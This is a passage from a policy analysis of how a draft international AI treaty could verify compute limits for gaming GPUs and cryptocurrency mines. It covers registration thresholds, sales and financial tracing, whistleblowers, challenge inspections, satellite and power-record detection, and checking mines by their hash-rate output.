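The technical body could ease the burden by letting owners of gaming cards register them without moving them, since the draft already allows different kinds of checks at different sites. Exempting consumer cards outright would be simpler but would leave a gap that grows as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, the limit on unregistered clusters would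 have to fall by a factor of 27 to remain equally safe, from 266 RTX 3080s to about ten, which is the size of one mining rig.

For this reason, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would affect far fewer owners of mining cards. One would regulate only clusters of at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 1,700 RTX 3080s), and the other only clusters of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 17,000).

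*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the political scientist Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. He argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. Among AI hardware, his objection applies best to gaming cards, because they are so widely scattered. But they are currently poor at training large models, and a treaty can tolerate many scattered cards if assembling them into a useful cluster is slow and easy to notice. The objection will become stronger if training across slow network links keeps improving.

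### Tracing the cards

Scher and colleagues would look for the largest clusters first. The table shows their schedule, with each cluster size converted into RTX 3080s. The training times are for H100s working at 8-bit precision. RTX 3080s working at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed would take about two and a half times as long.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Same speed in RTX 3080s | Time for H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding such clusters |
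|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 166,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 16,600 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1,660 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 266 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The main tool would be sales records for the previous few years from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers. These should reveal large buyers such as HIVE, but would be much less useful for finding ordinary Ethereum miners, who bought and sold cards a few at a time.

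The draft would also have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, or 17 RTX 3080s. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip outside a cluster because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once clusters are registered. That is plausible for AI chips, most of which are in data centers, but most gaming cards are outside clusters.

Governments could also buy back mining cards, including broken ones at a lower price, as the draft suggests for AI chips. Harper's low estimate for all the miners' cards in September 2022 was $7.2 billion, less than the capital cost of the Denton data center. A state that meant to cheat would keep its own cards, but a buyback would leave fewer for it to buy from others.

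Financial records could also reveal a large purchase. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors check whether an organization's cash flows add up. At 2022 values, cards equal to 10,000 H100s would have cost between $60 million and $166 million, not including servers. A state can forge its own accounts, as Baker and colleagues recognize, but it has less control over the books of foreign sellers and banks.

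People may be a better source than documents. According to Baker and colleagues, developers credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, and these lists leave out most of the people who built and ran the data centers. A mine needs only a few technicians, but converting one brings in electricians, pipefitters, network engineers and suppliers. Any of them might notice that the equipment going into a supposed Bitcoin mine was wrong for mining.

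The draft offers whistleblowers anonymous reporting channels and asylum for themselves and their families, and it voids any contract that forbids them to speak. For countries that watch their workers closely, Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees visit an office secured by the verifier at regular intervals and for equal lengths of time, so that their government could not tell who had reported something. They concede that a small, loyal and closely watched team might still keep a secret, and that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs.

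A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. A day is too short to turn an AI hall back into a mine, because the hall's racks weigh more than a ton each and have water piped to the chips.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. At that rate, visiting just the 137 American mines that the EIA identified would take almost seven years. Each inspection also needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless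 three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Adopting that rule would help the verifier more than raising the limit of 20.

### Why hidden sites are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why finding hidden capacity is likely to fail before the other two tasks, monitoring declared sites and keeping new chips from being diverted. As a last resort, inspectors can have a declared data center's power cut if they cannot establish what it is doing, and governments can halt production at the handful of factories that make new chips if inspectors cannot track them. Neither step works on chips that nobody knows about, and smaller sites are harder to notice.

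Old mining cards fall almost entirely under this hardest task, since most are not in declared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and leave open whether such cards could be used to violate the treaty. Their relatively optimistic conclusions about the other two tasks therefore don't apply to gaming cards.

Even for AI chips, the records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million chips by Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, so the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips, not counting gaming cards.

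The threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, is based on how large sites get rid of heat. A 10 MW AI site can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower beside such a small building stands out. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

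The direct test behind the threshold was small. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Since the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may also do better than one researcher with public images. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

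The test also measured only whether the program could recognize a data center among ordinary buildings, not whether it could tell one from a mine. A verifier of mines needs that second ability, because a large mine is easy to find but it is hard to work out what is inside.

Electricity records have the same weakness, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants draw steady power around the clock, as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Cryptocurrency mines add many more steady loads of this size and may outnumber data centers where power is cheap. A utility searching its records for steady 50 MW customers would find both.

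A mine's power use when electricity is expensive might help a verifier detect a switch to AI training. Bitcoin miners often shut down at those times because they lose little by stopping. If a mine that used to do this began running through every price spike, the verifier would have a reason to visit. But the owner might have signed a fixed-price power contract, and a mine that still shuts down could be training AI, since a training run can pause too.

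### Checking a mine by its output

Bitcoin mines produce evidence of their own work, which is a great advantage for a verifier. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can check some uses of computers almost with certainty by looking at the results, and give cryptocurrency mining as the main example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible and ready within a year.

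Both works concern AI chips whose owner claims to be mining with them. The hashes show how much of the chips' time went to mining. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar method for other work, such as scientific simulations. The operator collects receipts for each job, and these must add up to all the work the chips could have done. At a Bitcoin mine, where the ASICs cannot train a model, the hashes show how much of the electricity went to mining.

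By the earlier calculation, a mine that supplies 100 MW to Antminer S21s should produce 5.7 EH/s. The network averaged 957 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026. It creates about 450 new bitcoins a day, from 144 blocks worth 3.125 each, so the mine should earn

5.7 ÷ 957 × 450 ≈ 2.7 bitcoins per day

before transaction fees. If it consistently earned 1.9, about 30% of the power would be going to something other than efficient mining.

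Counting blocks would be too imprecise, because finding one depends on luck. The mine would find about 26 blocks in an average month, with a typical random variation of about five, or 20%. Shares, the easier-to-find results that miners send to their pool, are far more numerous. If each of the mine's 28,600 machines found one every ten seconds, the pool would receive about 10 million an hour, and the random error in an hour's count would be about 0.03%.

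An inspector could confirm that the hashes come from this building by asking the owner to switch off one hall for a few minutes. The power reading and the pool's count should then both drop by the amounts expected from the machines in that hall. Mines stop and start often enough that this would disrupt the owner's work very little.

Most of the remaining uncertainty lies in the machines' efficiency. Antminer S19s need about 34 joules per trillion hashes, so 100 MW of them would produce 2.9 EH/s. S21s can produce that much with 51 MW. If the verifier's inventory listed S19s but the hall held S21s, almost half of the power could go to other uses without the hash rate appearing too low. The verifier therefore has to inspect a random sample of machines and measure their consumption instead of relying on the owner's list.

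Even a careful inventory would leave some error, because efficiency varies with temperature, age and the owner's settings. The table shows what different shortfalls at a 100 MW mine could mean, assuming each H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts and runs at 40% of peak speed.

| Power unaccounted for | H100s it could run | Training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 13 MW | 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5 MW | 3,800 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
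| 0.4 MW | about 325 | 10²⁴ FLOP |

A 13% shortfall should stand out. But a 5% error, which would be good for a large mine with mixed equipment, could conceal a training run 12 times as large as the draft allows. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to account for 99.6% of the electricity. Output checks can show that a site is still mostly mining, but they cannot enforce limits as low as MIRI's unless inspectors also look for AI chips inside.

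### Rules for mining sites

The draft does not require anyone to declare a Bitcoin mine. Mining ASICs are not AI chips under its definitions, although most would count as "advanced computer chips", whose sale to countries outside the treaty needs permission. An owner could spend months rebuilding a whole mine for AI without telling anyone, because the first notice would come only 14 days before the AI chips moved.

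Four additions would close most of this gap:

- **Declaration:** owners report each mine's location, power supply and machines.
- **Inspection:** inspectors visit declared mines routinely, without using up challenge inspections.
- **Output accounts:** owners report electricity use every month, and their pools confirm the hash rate.
- **Notice of conversion:** owners announce any new chillers, generators, high-power racks or fast fiber before installing them.

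Declarations and output accounts would take companies little time. The EIA expected its abandoned survey, which asked for much of the same information, to take each company half an hour a month. Inspections would take much more work, but there is precedent for the number required. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues report that it uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could likewise put cameras at a mine's loading doors and seals on its unused halls, then return only a few times a year.

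The cost depends mainly on the smallest mine the rules cover. A threshold of 1 MW would include mines with room for fewer than 800 H100s, but also many small operations whose owners would prefer to avoid inspections. A threshold of 10 MW would be much cheaper and would match the size of mine that satellites can find, but it is far too high for a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners of small mines could instead file declarations and face occasional random visits.

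Some miners would object on grounds of commercial secrecy, as the Texas Blockchain Council did to some of the EIA's questions. They do have secrets, especially their electricity prices and how they tune their machines. A verifier needs to know how much power a mine uses but not what the owner pays for it. The computation is not secret, since every miner runs the same public algorithm and the pool already sees the results. Checking an AI data center, by contrast, may expose model parameters, code and customers' data. Mines should therefore be among the easiest large computing sites to open to inspectors, provided the law lets the government share site-level data with them.

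Objections based on sovereignty are harder to answer. Some states, such as Bhutan, own mines, and a government may not want foreigners in a building beside a power station or an army base. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. That would be reasonable for a military data center with secrets to protect, but a Bitcoin mine has no comparable need. If a state wanted this exception for a mine, the verifier could ask it to move the machines somewhere less sensitive.

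China's government would have to declare mines that its law forbids, and their owners would expect to lose their machines if they came forward. An amnesty for miners who registered would help, but it would undermine the ban. Alternatively, the treaty could treat an undeclared mine as a reason for an inspection rather than as a breach, so that the government could report one without admitting a violation. Neither solution would reach mines that local officials protect.

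Some companies would resist giving notice of a conversion because it would reveal their plans to competitors. But large listed miners already announce their AI contracts to investors, and in Texas the state construction register shows some of the building work. The verifier could also keep the notices confidential.

A state running a covert program would not file a notice, but the requirement would still be useful. Today, new chillers at a mine are weak evidence of a conversion to AI, because the owner may have bought water-cooled ASICs. If every owner had to announce such work, whatever its purpose, installing chillers at a declared mine without notice would itself be a violation. Since conversions take months, the verifier could demand an explanation before any AI chips arrived.
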